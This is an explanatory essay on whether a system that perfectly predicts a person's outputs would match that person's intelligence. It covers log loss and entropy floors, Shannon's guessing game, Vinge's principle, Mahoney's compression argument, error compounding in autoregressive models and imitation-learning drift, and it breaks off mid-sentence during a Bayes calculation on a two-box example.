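# Would a system that perfectly predicts a person be as intelligent as that person?

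## What does it mean to predict a person perfectly?

The argument from prediction to intelligence holds that a system able to predict everything a person would say or do must be at least as intelligent as that person. Suppose a computer system reads a physicist's half-written paper and always correctly predicts her next sentence. It does equally well with her letters, her referee reports and her replies to students. When she is about to find a mistake in a calculation, the system predicts the correction before she writes it. Anyone with a question for the physicist could then ask the system instead. According to the argument, whatever intelligence goes into her answers must therefore be in the system too.

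Researchers have made similar claims about predicting text. Matt Mahoney held in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that predicting text as well as a human does "is equivalent to solving the artificial intelligence problem". The mathematician Geordie Williamson argues in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) that a system very good at predicting text "necessarily has some sort of understanding". These conclusions differ, and neither author starts from the perfect prediction of one person. Whether any version of the argument works depends on what counts as perfect prediction and what "as intelligent" means.

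### Probabilities and the entropy floor

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, which are units such as words or parts of words. Williamson splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of them for "echidna". Next-token prediction means giving each possible next token a probability that is conditional on all the tokens so far. For example, "electron" is rare in general but likely after "the charge of the". Predicting a person's whole next response is the same task on a larger scale, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

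Predicting a missing word or symbol can be easy or very hard. In one of Williamson's examples, a word is missing from a passage about a monkey called Genius at the opening of a 1909 algebra book, and a reader can only make reasonable guesses. In another, the missing token is in a proof from Robin Hartshorne's graduate textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. Most mathematicians could tell that it is a symbol for some point, and a reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be almost certain which point.

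Even a perfect predictor can't be certain of everything a person will do. Suppose someone accepts 70% of the invitations she receives, and nothing a predictor can observe separates the times she says yes from the times she says no. The best it can do is give "yes" a probability of 70% each time, and that forecast isn't a mistake even when she declines.

Log loss makes this exact. It is the penalty for a prediction, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened; with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An outcome that had a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and an outcome that had a quarter costs 2. Certainty costs nothing when it is right and an infinite amount when it is wrong. For the predictor that gives 70%, the average loss is

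−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.881 bits per answer.

This is the entropy floor, the lowest average log loss any predictor can reach with the given information. It is above zero because the source itself varies. A predictor that gives 60% averages −0.7 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.912 bits, of which only the roughly 0.031 bits above the floor are avoidable. In general, if the true probabilities are p and the predictor's are q, the gap is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over all outcomes. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every outcome.

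If a person answers "yes" 70% of the time, predictors that give "yes" a probability of 60%, 70% and 99% will all guess "yes" and be right 70% of the time. Counting correct guesses therefore doesn't distinguish them, even though the 99% predictor is overconfident and has an average log loss of about 2 bits per answer, more than twice the lowest achievable average.

A perfect predictor is a system whose probabilities for a person's next output equal the true ones in every situation covered. No system can predict the person better on average. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that the process that generates data is a perfect model of itself, and that no other model can achieve a higher expected likelihood.

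### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, wanted to know the limit on how well English can be predicted. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he asked a subject to guess a short, unfamiliar passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and a space. After each guess, Shannon told the subject the correct character, and the subject guessed the next one with the text so far in view. In a typical run, the subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, or 69%. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where a text can continue in more ways.

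In a second version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and only 8 took more than five. Similar scores were typical for ordinary literary English. Subjects generally did somewhat worse on newspaper prose, poetry and scientific work, so the physicist's papers would be harder to predict than a novel.

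Shannon then took a hundred samples from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian* to see how much the preceding text helps. When the subject could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess at the next letter was right 80 times in 100. Shannon calculated from the full set of counts that the entropy of English, given that much context, lies between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, against 4.76 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. He acknowledged considerable sampling error, and his proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal guesser, which no human subject is.

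He got a range because guesses show only how a person ranks the possible symbols. As Mahoney explains, many different sets of probabilities produce the same ranking, just as the 60%, 70% and 99% predictors all put "yes" first. *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (Cover and King, 1978) replaced the guesses with bets. Subjects bet money on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1, so the growth of a subject's capital measured how much probability she had placed on the symbols that came next. Mahoney reports estimates of 1.3 to 1.7 bits per character for individual subjects, and 1.3 when their results were combined. He thinks these values are too high because people tend to overrate unlikely events. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model instead of a human and also estimated roughly one bit per character.

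The part of Shannon's paper most relevant to predicting a person is a thought experiment. His record of the first game had a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every wrong one. Shannon pointed out that an identical twin of the subject could restore the full text from this record, even though most of the information appears to be missing. The twin guesses each letter in turn. If the record shows a dash, his guess must be correct, because he guesses exactly as the subject did, and he writes it down. If the record shows a letter, he copies it. He therefore always has the same text in front of him that the subject had. The twin has to be "mathematically, not just biologically identical", so that he responds in the same way to the same problem.

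A program that guessed 80 letters in 100 correctly would equal the subject's score, but it might get a different 80 right and so restore the passage wrongly. Mahoney's claim about solving artificial intelligence concerns this kind of program, which predicts text as well as people do. The system that predicts the physicist is closer to the twin, because it has to reproduce her responses, including her mistakes.

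The twin always gives the same answer as the subject, which a perfect predictor may not do. The twin can do this because Shannon assumed that the subject's guesses do not vary by chance. If choices do vary by chance, even exact copies of a person will sometimes disagree. Two copies of the person who accepts 70% of her invitations, each deciding independently, would give the same answer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). They are still behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they produce the same outputs with the same probabilities in the same situations. A perfect predictor can be equivalent to the person in this sense, but its answer on a given day may differ from hers.

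### How language models learn

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) observes that performance at Shannon's game is now essentially the objective function for training large language models. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed a neural network a very large body of text. The network gives probabilities for each next token, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps that lower the log loss. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that the training corpus contains more than ten trillion tokens of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages, a base model asked for the capital of Italy may well add another quiz question, because quiz questions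 in its training data usually come in lists.

Developers therefore train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes scores based on human preferences from scores based on checking the result, as in mathematics or programming. For Olmo 3, a family of models with unusually full documentation, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining the smaller model, 150 billion for an intermediate stage and 45 billion for everything afterwards across the family. By that count, training after the intermediate stage is less than 1% of the total, though token counts are a poor guide to how much behaviour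 changes. The largest systems go through the same kinds of stages. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a system act as its developers intend). A model trained this way is no longer only a predictor of text, which limits how directly the argument applies to it.

### What "perfectly" leaves open

The definition of a perfect predictor refers to "every situation covered", and how demanding it is depends on how many situations that includes. On a weak reading, the system has to match everything the physicist has written or will write. On a strong reading, it has to match what she would say to any possible question, including the vast majority that nobody will ever ask. Shannon's paper contains both readings. The twin needs to agree with the subject on only a single passage. To do without the twin,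 Shannon proposed asking the subject in advance for a guess after every possible sequence of N letters, which would cover passages that no one has written.

The argument needs the strong reading, because if the system is to stand in for the physicist, people will ask it things they never asked her. It is also much harder to show that a system meets this reading. Any test samples a finite number of situations, and an average over them can hide a serious failure in a rare one. For example, an excess loss of 10 bits on a question that comes up once in a million adds only 0.00001 bits to the average.

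Whether a prediction is perfect also depends on what the predictor may observe. Suppose the person who accepts 70% of her invitations accepts 90% after a good night's sleep and 50% after a bad one, with equal numbers of each. For a predictor that knows how she slept, the floor drops from 0.881 bits to about 0.734. The 70% forecast is therefore perfect only for a predictor that lacks this information.

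*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) notes that more context can never raise the entropy of what comes next. In real text, more context keeps lowering it. Shannon had thought that the entropy of English levels off after about 100 letters. Scheibner and colleagues tested four language models on his game with much longer contexts. At 100 characters the models' losses fell within his bounds, but on general web text they kept falling out to about 10,000 characters with no sign of a plateau, though on poetry they did seem to level off. How predictable a writer is therefore depends on what the system has to work from. A system with the physicist's notebooks and letters as well as her published papers has a lower floor on its error than one with only the papers. For a system that could read the full state of her brain, the floor might be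 close to zero, if little in a brain happens by chance.

This also makes perfection difficult to recognise from outside. Lufkin and colleagues found that their models' average loss was close to the average uncertainty in the models' own predictions, and warned that such agreement does not show that the probabilities are right. In the invitations example, a predictor that knows how the person slept but ignores it and gives 70% every day has a stated uncertainty of 0.881 bits and an average loss of 0.881 bits, even though 70% is the wrong probability every day.

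Entropy also doesn't reflect how long a prediction takes to compute. Suppose the physicist orders her measurements using a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits that look random. A predictor with unlimited time could try every possible seed, rule out those that don't fit the digits so far, and soon predict the rest with certainty. A predictor with a realistic amount of time can't tell the digits from random ones, so its loss stays at about one bit per binary digit. Finzi and colleagues use such generators, which cryptographers conjecture but have not proved to exist, to argue that randomness depends on the observer's computing power. "The lowest loss any predictor can reach" may therefore be zero for one machine and far from zero for another, given the same data. Speed also matters in practice, since a system that needed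 a century to predict the physicist's next remark could not hold a conversation in her place.

### What "as intelligent" could mean

The phrase "as intelligent as that person" is also vague. On one reading, a system is as intelligent as the physicist if it can solve the problems she can solve, at least as often as she does. Mahoney's claim is of this type, and exams or work samples can test it. Perfect prediction is an odd standard for this kind of intelligence because it requires predicting the physicist's errors as well as her successes, so a system that corrected her mistakes would predict her less accurately even though it was better at physics.

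On a second reading, being as intelligent as a person means having equal understanding. Two students can hand in the same correct solution when one derived it and the other memorised it, and most teachers would credit only the first with understanding the problem. A follow-up question normally exposes the second student, but a perfect predictor on the strong reading would pass every follow-up that the physicist would pass, so we could not use such questions to tell them apart. Some conclude that there is no difference left to find. Others hold that understanding depends on how a system arrives at its answers, so identical answers are not enough to establish it. Williamson's conclusion concerns this second reading. His example from Hartshorne's textbook partly supports it, because a human reader does need some geometry to fill the gap with confidence, but the example leaves open whether every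 system that fills the gap needs geometry too.

The third reading is that the system has a mind, with thoughts about physics and perhaps conscious experience, as the physicist has. Someone could accept that the system performs as well as she does, and even that it understands physics in some sense, but still deny that it experiences anything. Performance is the reading most directly connected to prediction, because a correct prediction of the physicist's answer contains the answer.

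## Why would a perfect predictor be able to do what the person can do?

The simplest version of the argument is about chess. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Suppose a woman could always predict Deep Blue's next move. She could play that move herself in every position. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia for which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, she would play "at least as well as Deep Blue". She might play better, since she could choose a different move whenever she saw a stronger one.

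Yudkowsky mostly uses the argument in reverse. If predicting Deep Blue's moves is enough to play like Deep Blue, then anyone who can't play like Deep Blue can't predict its moves. Its programmers therefore gave up being able to predict its moves when they made it stronger than themselves. Vinge's Principle is the general claim that a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, most adults can work out the best play, so even a far more intelligent opponent can't find better moves.

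The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* recounts that he once tried a similar story, and the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To write the character's lines, Vinge would have had to know what someone that intelligent would say. Authors can partly get around this by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, as the novelist Larry Niven observed. They can also choose only puzzles they know how to solve, because readers can't ask the character their own questions. An argument about real predictors has to rule out both tricks.

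### The argument in steps

The general argument, with those conditions included, runs as follows:

1. Prediction: in every situation within some range, the system's probabilities for the person's next output equal the true ones.
2. Coverage: every situation that will come up when the system takes the person's place is within that range.
3. Speed: the system produces its probabilities quickly enough for the task.
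4. Freedom to act: the system, or someone using it, can draw an output from those probabilities and give it as an answer or make it as a move.
5. Scoring: how well anyone does at the task depends only on their outputs and the situations in which they produce them.
6. Conclusion: the system can do the task as well as the person does, on average.

Going from prediction to action is easier in the chess example than it is for a person. If Deep Blue always makes the same move in a given position, its predictor can name that move. But a perfect predictor of a person may have only probabilities, and it isn't obvious that drawing words at random from them would produce answers as good as the person's.

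### From probabilities to conversations

Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* addresses this step for text, as part of a case for using text compression as a test of AI. The best code for a text with probability P is log₂(1/P) bits long, which equals the log loss, so good compression requires good probabilities. Mahoney connects this with intelligence through the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

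Suppose that a machine can compute the probability of any string of text, including whole dialogues. Then for any question q and answer a,

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the question followed by the answer. For example, if one dialogue in a million opens with "What are roses?", and one in four million opens with that question and the answer "Flowers", then "Flowers" has a probability of one quarter as an answer. The machine should give it a quarter of the time. Since q can be the entire dialogue so far, the same formula handles follow-up questions. The machine's answers then have the same distribution as the human's, and the judge has nothing to go on.

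Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share one distribution P. He argues that dropping this assumption makes the machine's task easier, because a judge who expects people to differ will attribute some odd answers to normal variation. To replace a particular physicist, the machine would need her distribution instead of P, but the formula is the same.

Dividing by P(q) cancels out how common the question is, so the formula works in principle even for rare questions. It fails only if P(q) is zero, because zero divided by zero is undefined. The probabilities of dialogues that could take place therefore don't determine what the physicist would say to a question that nobody would ever ask her. The coverage premise has to include such questions separately.

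Many predictors work one token at a time and never compute the probability of a whole answer. The chain rule of probability shows that this makes no difference. If h is everything said so far and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the tokens of a response, then

P(x₁x₂…xₙ | h) = P(x₁ | h) × P(x₂ | h, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | h, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The system draws the first token from its probabilities, adds it to the text, draws the second token given the first, and so on. Its probability of writing a particular response is the product of the probabilities at each step. A perfect predictor's probability at each step equals the person's, so the products are equal too. Suppose the person who declines 30% of her invitations adds "sorry" to 90% of her refusals. She says "No, sorry" 27% of the time. The system writes "No" 30% of the time and follows it with "sorry" in 90% of those cases, so it also writes "No, sorry" 27%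 of the time.

The proof extends to a conversation with someone else. The probability of the whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of each turn, given the words exchanged so far. If the system takes the person's place, the interviewer's probabilities stay the same because they depend only on those words, and the system's probabilities equal the person's. Every possible conversation is therefore as likely as before, so no interviewer could do better than guess which of the two was answering, however carefully they chose their questions. This behavioural equivalence follows from the first four premises.

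Perfectly predicting a person is enough to pass a Turing test, but a machine that passes may be a poor predictor. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) imagined a judge who picks whichever contestant's answers are less surprising on average. Suppose the judge knows that the person accepts 70% of her invitations. Her own answers have an average surprisal of 0.881 bits, while those of a machine that always says "yes" average only −log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.515 bits, so the judge takes the machine for the human. A judge who asked about a hundred invitations and counted the refusals would catch the machine.

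### RandomBlue

The proof requires the true probabilities, but a forecaster can be calibrated without having them. Calibration means that the events to which she gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows how little knowledge this can require. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, a forecaster who knows only the rules of chess can give each one a 5% probability of being played. Deep Blue will make one of the 20, so exactly 5% of her forecasts come true, and she is perfectly calibrated.

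RandomBlue is an imaginary player that draws its moves from an observer's calibrated probabilities. In this example, the observer gives every legal move the same probability, so RandomBlue would lose to almost anyone. If Deep Blue had 20 legal moves at every turn and always made the same move in a given position, RandomBlue's chance of matching it for 40 moves would be about 1 in 10⁵². The problem shows up in log loss but not in calibration. The observer loses log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits on every move, while a perfect predictor of Deep Blue would lose nothing.

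Knowing some chess reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. In an earlier post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky imagined a player that picks its moves at random, weighted by his own estimates of what Kasparov would do. He expected it to make occasional "dreadful moves which the real-life Kasparov would never make". Some commenters objected that a calibrated forecaster would assign zero probability to moves that Kasparov would never make.

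But a forecaster can be calibrated over many positions without being right about each one. Suppose ten moves in every position look strange to him, and he gives each a 1% chance. In one position out of ten, one of these moves is brilliant and Kasparov plays it, so strange moves turn up as often as the forecaster predicted. A player that draws its moves from his forecasts also makes a strange move in one position out of ten, but it picks among the ten at random. Kasparov would have rejected about 99 in 100 of its strange moves.

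The forecaster also knows that Kasparov will probably win, but his move probabilities leave this out. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky admits that he would make the same guesses about Kasparov's moves as about a lesser grandmaster's, yet he would expect Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. This knowledge also affects how the forecaster should react to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, it has probably found something he missed and he should expect to do worse, whereas if RandomBlue makes that move, he should expect to win sooner. The true probabilities for both players' moves would leave nothing out, because anyone with enough computing power could multiply them along every possible line of play to get the chance of each result.

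Predicting an outcome is also much easier than predicting the actions that lead to it. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can be confident that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn or drive the route himself. Similarly, a colleague may be sure that the physicist will find the mistake in her calculation but not know what the correction is. The argument applies only to a system that predicts the correction itself.

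### Predicting Einstein in 1905

Suppose that in January 1905 a system had Albert Einstein's letters and notes and everything he had read, and gave perfect probabilities for what he would write next. That year he wrote papers on light quanta, the motion of small particles in a liquid, and special relativity. The system could not be certain of his sentences, and perhaps not of his discoveries either. But if he had a 40% chance of reaching special relativity that year, given everything the system could observe, then a continuation drawn from the system's probabilities would have the same 40% chance of containing the theory.

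In January 1905, the owner of a system that perfectly predicted Einstein could, with some luck, have read the theory of special relativity months before he wrote it down. No document contained the theory yet, so the system could not have copied it. Something in the system would have had to do the work of getting from the physics of 1904 to special relativity, or find another way to the same result.

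Repeating the papers today takes far less. A file that contains their text can supply every next word with certainty, at a log loss of zero. On these particular papers the file even beats the system of 1905, which had to spread its probability over everything Einstein might have written. The difference appears when a reader writes in to ask why the speed of light should be the same for all observers, or what would change if it weren't. The system of 1905 can produce Einstein's reply, and the file has none. (A stored list with a reply to every possible question would pass this test too, and it needs a separate argument.)

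Mahoney's compression benchmark has a rule against the same trick. It counts the size of the decompression program along with the compressed data, because otherwise a contestant could shrink the data to nothing by hiding a copy of the text in the program. Mahoney notes that testing on unpublished text would also work. In January 1905, nobody had yet written the papers Einstein published later that year, so a system predicting him then could not have copied them.

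The same system would have reproduced Einstein's errors. His 1905 doctoral dissertation, on the size of molecules, contained a calculation mistake that he corrected in 1911. A perfect predictor would have been as likely as Einstein to make that mistake, so anyone who used it to find the size of a molecule would have run the same risk of getting a wrong figure. The premises imply that the system would perform as well as the person in the situations covered, and would fail as often.

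Bowery (2005) drew a stronger conclusion in *The C-Prize*, which proposed a prize for compressing text. Bowery argued that anyone who can predict what a person will say has modelled that person's mental processes, and so has "a superset of their mental faculties". The numbered premises concern only outputs, so this conclusion needs the further premise that nothing can predict a person's words without modelling the processes behind them. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever makes a similar claim, that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it.

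### Coverage, speed and freedom to act

The coverage premise is the most demanding because it requires perfect prediction on the strong reading. It also includes conversations that the system has partly written, since the system has to continue from its own earlier answers. A perfect predictor can do this without trouble because its answers are ones the person might have given, but an imperfect one can drift into conversations she would never have had.

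Coverage also depends on what the system relies on. A chess player with a copy of Deep Blue on a hidden laptop can predict Deep Blue's every move. But the player is as strong as Deep Blue only when using the laptop, which is why Arbital adds "without machine aid" to its statement about predicting the program. Similarly, a system that predicted the physicist by phoning to ask her would stop working once she stopped answering. A system can replace someone only if its predictions don't depend on that person being available.

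A reader's objection on the same Arbital entry shows why the speed premise matters. A person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all of its computations by hand, though the reader concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. If the program examined 100 million positions a second and a person needed one second for each, the person would take more than three years to reproduce one second of the program's search. Without a time limit, anyone who could work through the program by hand would count as Deep Blue's equal at chess. A predictor's slowness matters less for work with no deadline, such as proving a theorem.

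In chess and conversation, knowing the move or the sentence is nearly all it takes to produce it. Other activities also require physical skill or authority. Someone might predict exactly where a tennis champion will place every serve and still be unable to hit one, and a clerk who always knows how a judge will rule has no power to issue the ruling. Mahoney restricts his claim to systems that read and write text. He grants that some abilities, such as swimming, can't be learned from words, but he doubts that any test in words could detect their absence. A perfect predictor of what a swimmer says could therefore discuss swimming as well as the swimmer does, but might be unable to swim.

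### Is predicting a choice the same as choosing?

One might object that predicting a choice is different from making it. Deep Blue compares the possible moves and picks the one it rates most likely to win. A predictor of Deep Blue only has to work out which move Deep Blue will pick. It need not have the goal of winning, and by itself it doesn't play the moves it predicts.

All of this is true, but it doesn't change the conclusion about performance. With one added rule, "make the predicted move", a perfect predictor of Deep Blue would play chess as well as Deep Blue does, whether or not it had any goal of its own. Someone who thinks that choosing requires wanting something can deny that this system chooses its moves, but must then accept that a system can play world-class chess without choosing anything. The objection does matter to whether the system has a mind, because the premises leave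 open whether it wants or intends anything.

The missing goals would not show up in the system's behaviour either. If the physicist learned that a rival was about to publish, she might hurry, skip a check and submit a paper with a mistake. A perfect predictor given the same news would be just as likely to produce the hurried paper, because her wish to publish first helps determine what she writes.

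## What goes wrong when a predictor takes the person's place?

Every real predictor's probabilities differ somewhat from the true ones, and its average error can be small even if it fails seriously on a rare token. Suppose the physicist is writing a paper of 10,000 tokens, and the key step of the derivation depends on one of them, a minus sign. She is certain to write it. A system predicts the rest of the paper as well as possible but gives the minus sign a probability of only 1/32. This adds log₂ 32 = 5 bits of loss on that token, which raises the average loss by only 0.0005 bits per token.

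At roughly one bit per character, the extra loss is about 1/8,000 of the total loss. But if the system writes the paper in her place, it gets the derivation wrong 31 times out of 32.

### The last bits

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) argued from the same fact that predicting text well enough requires intelligence. He described how a language model's loss falls during training. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings the loss down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. The sentences begin to make sense at about 2 bits, so almost everything a reader would call understanding has to be learned as the loss falls below that level.

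One of his examples is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that hasn't learned gender and gives "he" and "she" equal probability has 1 bit of extra loss on that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only about 0.014 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Describing someone in a story as dead ten sentences after describing him as alive adds less than 0.0001 bits per character.

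Branwen estimated human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thought the models of the time were more than 0.4 bits worse. He thought closing that gap would require causal reasoning, common sense and insight into other people's motives, because the models had already learned the easy regularities. He wrote that "the last bits are deepest" and compared this with everyday life, where nearly everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it. People differ more in rare and unfamiliar choices, and one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison.

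Some research supports the idea that models learn rare skills last. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that models learn skills in separate chunks, starting with those they use most often. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, this would explain why loss falls regularly as models and datasets grow. They confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) also attributes the regular fall to increasingly rare features in natural data.

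But predicting a rare token need not require any reasoning. A ten-digit phone number that appears in a few documents adds about 33 bits to the loss each time until the model memorises it, and memorising it takes no intelligence. The last bits of loss come from facts like this as well as from minus signs in derivations, and the average loss doesn't distinguish them. Branwen worried that a model might keep absorbing literal facts without ever learning to reason, or might need more text than exists. He wrote that he had never found the argument convincing until GPT-3 showed it working in practice. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* suggests that the abilities people care about might reduce the loss so little that nobody could detect the difference without far larger test sets.

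### Do errors accumulate?

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that small errors are fatal to any system that writes one token at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports a version of the argument from his slides. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

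(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 700 tokens at this error rate, and about every 70 tokens if e is 1%. Better training can lower e, and cutting it to 0.0001 would make about 90% of thousand-token answers correct. But if e stays above some fixed positive value, long enough answers are almost always wrong.

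Miranda accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a system can never recover from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose a system still averages one error per 1,000 tokens, but the errors come in bursts of ten because it tends to misread a question completely or not at all. A burst then begins about once every 10,000 tokens, so about 90% of thousand-token answers contain no errors.

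The assumption about recovery matters even more. The physicist also makes slips, and she would rarely finish a correct paper if she couldn't fix them. Miranda suggests a model in which a system can leave the track and return to it. If it leaves with probability 0.1% per token and returns with probability 5%, it will be on track about 98% of the time (0.05/0.051), however long the answer is. The 5% is only an illustration, but recovery is realistic where a system can check its work. For example, Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, can reject an invalid step so that the system tries another. Miranda proposes testing whether this model fits success rates at different lengths better than LeCun's formula does, but reports no results.

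Performance on long problems is evidence against the simple formula. The Decoder reports a debate in which Adam Brown pointed out to LeCun that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. If a solution takes 5,000 tokens, including the working, a system with LeCun's 0.1% error rate per token and no way to recover from errors would succeed less than 1% of the time. Either the error rate is far lower on such problems or the systems recover from many of their errors.

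### How far apart can two writers drift?

LeCun's argument is about correct answers, whereas a system that stands in for the physicist has to match what she would write. The match is exact for text of any length if the system's probabilities are exact, and information theory limits the difference if they are slightly wrong.

The expected excess log loss of a predictor is also known as its relative entropy. The chain rule for relative entropy states that the excess on a whole text equals the sum of the expected excesses on its tokens. An excess of 0.001 bits per token therefore comes to 0.01 bits over 10 tokens and 1 bit over 1,000. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference V between the two distributions over whole outputs. If D is the total excess in bits,

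V ≤ √(D × ln 2 / 2).

This gives V ≤ 0.06 for 10 tokens and V ≤ 0.59 for 1,000.

V is the largest difference in probability between her output and the system's on any yes-or-no property, such as "contains the right answer" or "would convince the referee". With a limit of 0.06, the probability of any such property differs by at most 6 percentage points between her answers and the system's. If 80% of her ten-token answers are right, at least 74% of the system's are. If 80% of her thousand-token answers are right, only 21% of the system's are guaranteed to be. A judge who sees one text, equally likely to come from either of them, could identify the writer at most 53% of the time for 10 tokens and 79% for 1,000.

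The true difference may be much smaller than these limits, and even a large difference may not matter. Suppose the physicist chooses at random between "toward" and "towards", and the system gives "towards" a probability of 51.9% instead of 50%. The system's excess on each choice is about 0.001 bits. After 1,000 such choices V is about 0.45, so someone who counted the spellings could often tell who wrote the text, but the physics would be just as good. The missing minus sign produces half that average excess and ruins almost every paper. Over a paper's 10,000 tokens the excess totals 5 bits, for which Pinsker's limit is above 1 and so rules out no value of V.

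LeCun's formula exactly describes one kind of drift. If a system puts 0.1% of its probability at every step on tokens the physicist would never write, 63% of its thousand-token texts will contain at least one such token. But those texts need not be incoherent or false. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes this point, while accepting that small differences at each step make the probabilities of long texts diverge.

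### Situations the teacher never met

The average of 0.001 bits was measured on texts that the physicist wrote. Once the system has written a sentence she would never have written, that average no longer measures how accurate its next predictions are. The same problem affects any machine that learns by imitation. Suppose a self-driving car is trained on recordings of a good driver, which show the road almost entirely from the middle of the lane. If the car makes a small steering error and drifts towards the verge, it reaches a position the driver never had to recover from, and it may steer badly again.

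*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much harm this can do. Suppose a learner makes the wrong choice in a fraction ε of the situations its teacher gets into, and each bad step adds at most 1 to its penalty. If the learner then acts alone for T steps, its total penalty can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. The limit grows with the square of T because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and more steps afterwards in which to do badly. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200. If mistakes had no after-effects, the learner would average only 0.1 and 0.2 mistakes on these tasks. The limit is for the worst case, and a learner that easily gets back to familiar situations does much better.

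In 2011, Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, and the teacher states what she would have done in each situation the learner reached. Her answers go into the training data, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. The possible excess then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that any single mistake does only limited harm if the teacher takes over afterward. That condition fails if, for example, one mistake sends a car over a cliff. Applying DAgger to the physicist would mean showing her thousands of papers half-written by the system and asking how she would continue each one.

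*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* separates this build-up of errors during generation from a problem that starts in training. In ordinary pretraining, the model always sees the correct text so far when it predicts the next token. Suppose the text is a route through a maze. After the first turn, most steps follow easily from the one before, so a model can predict them well without learning how to choose the first turn. When it has to produce a route itself, it starts in the wrong direction. On a simple planning task, the paper found that models with two different architectures failed completely, even on problems like those they had trained on. Copying the later steps more reliably would not help, because the route depends on the first turn, which the models had not learned to choose.

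### Acting without the person's knowledge

A predictor that takes a person's place can fail even when its probabilities are exact. People often act on knowledge that the record of their behaviour leaves out, such as what they heard in a phone call or read on an instrument. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with either arrangement equally likely. An expert learns where the prize is and always opens that box. The record shows only which box she opened and what she found in it.

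A system that has learned this record perfectly gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Given that the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty. Both predictions are correct, and no predictor with the same information could do better.

Now the system takes the expert's place, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It picks a box at random, using its predicted probabilities, and gets, say, box 1. It then predicts the next entry in the record as before, again giving a prize a probability of 100%. In fact it wins only half the time, while the expert wins every time.

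The mistake is in how the system treats its own choice. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the prize is there as

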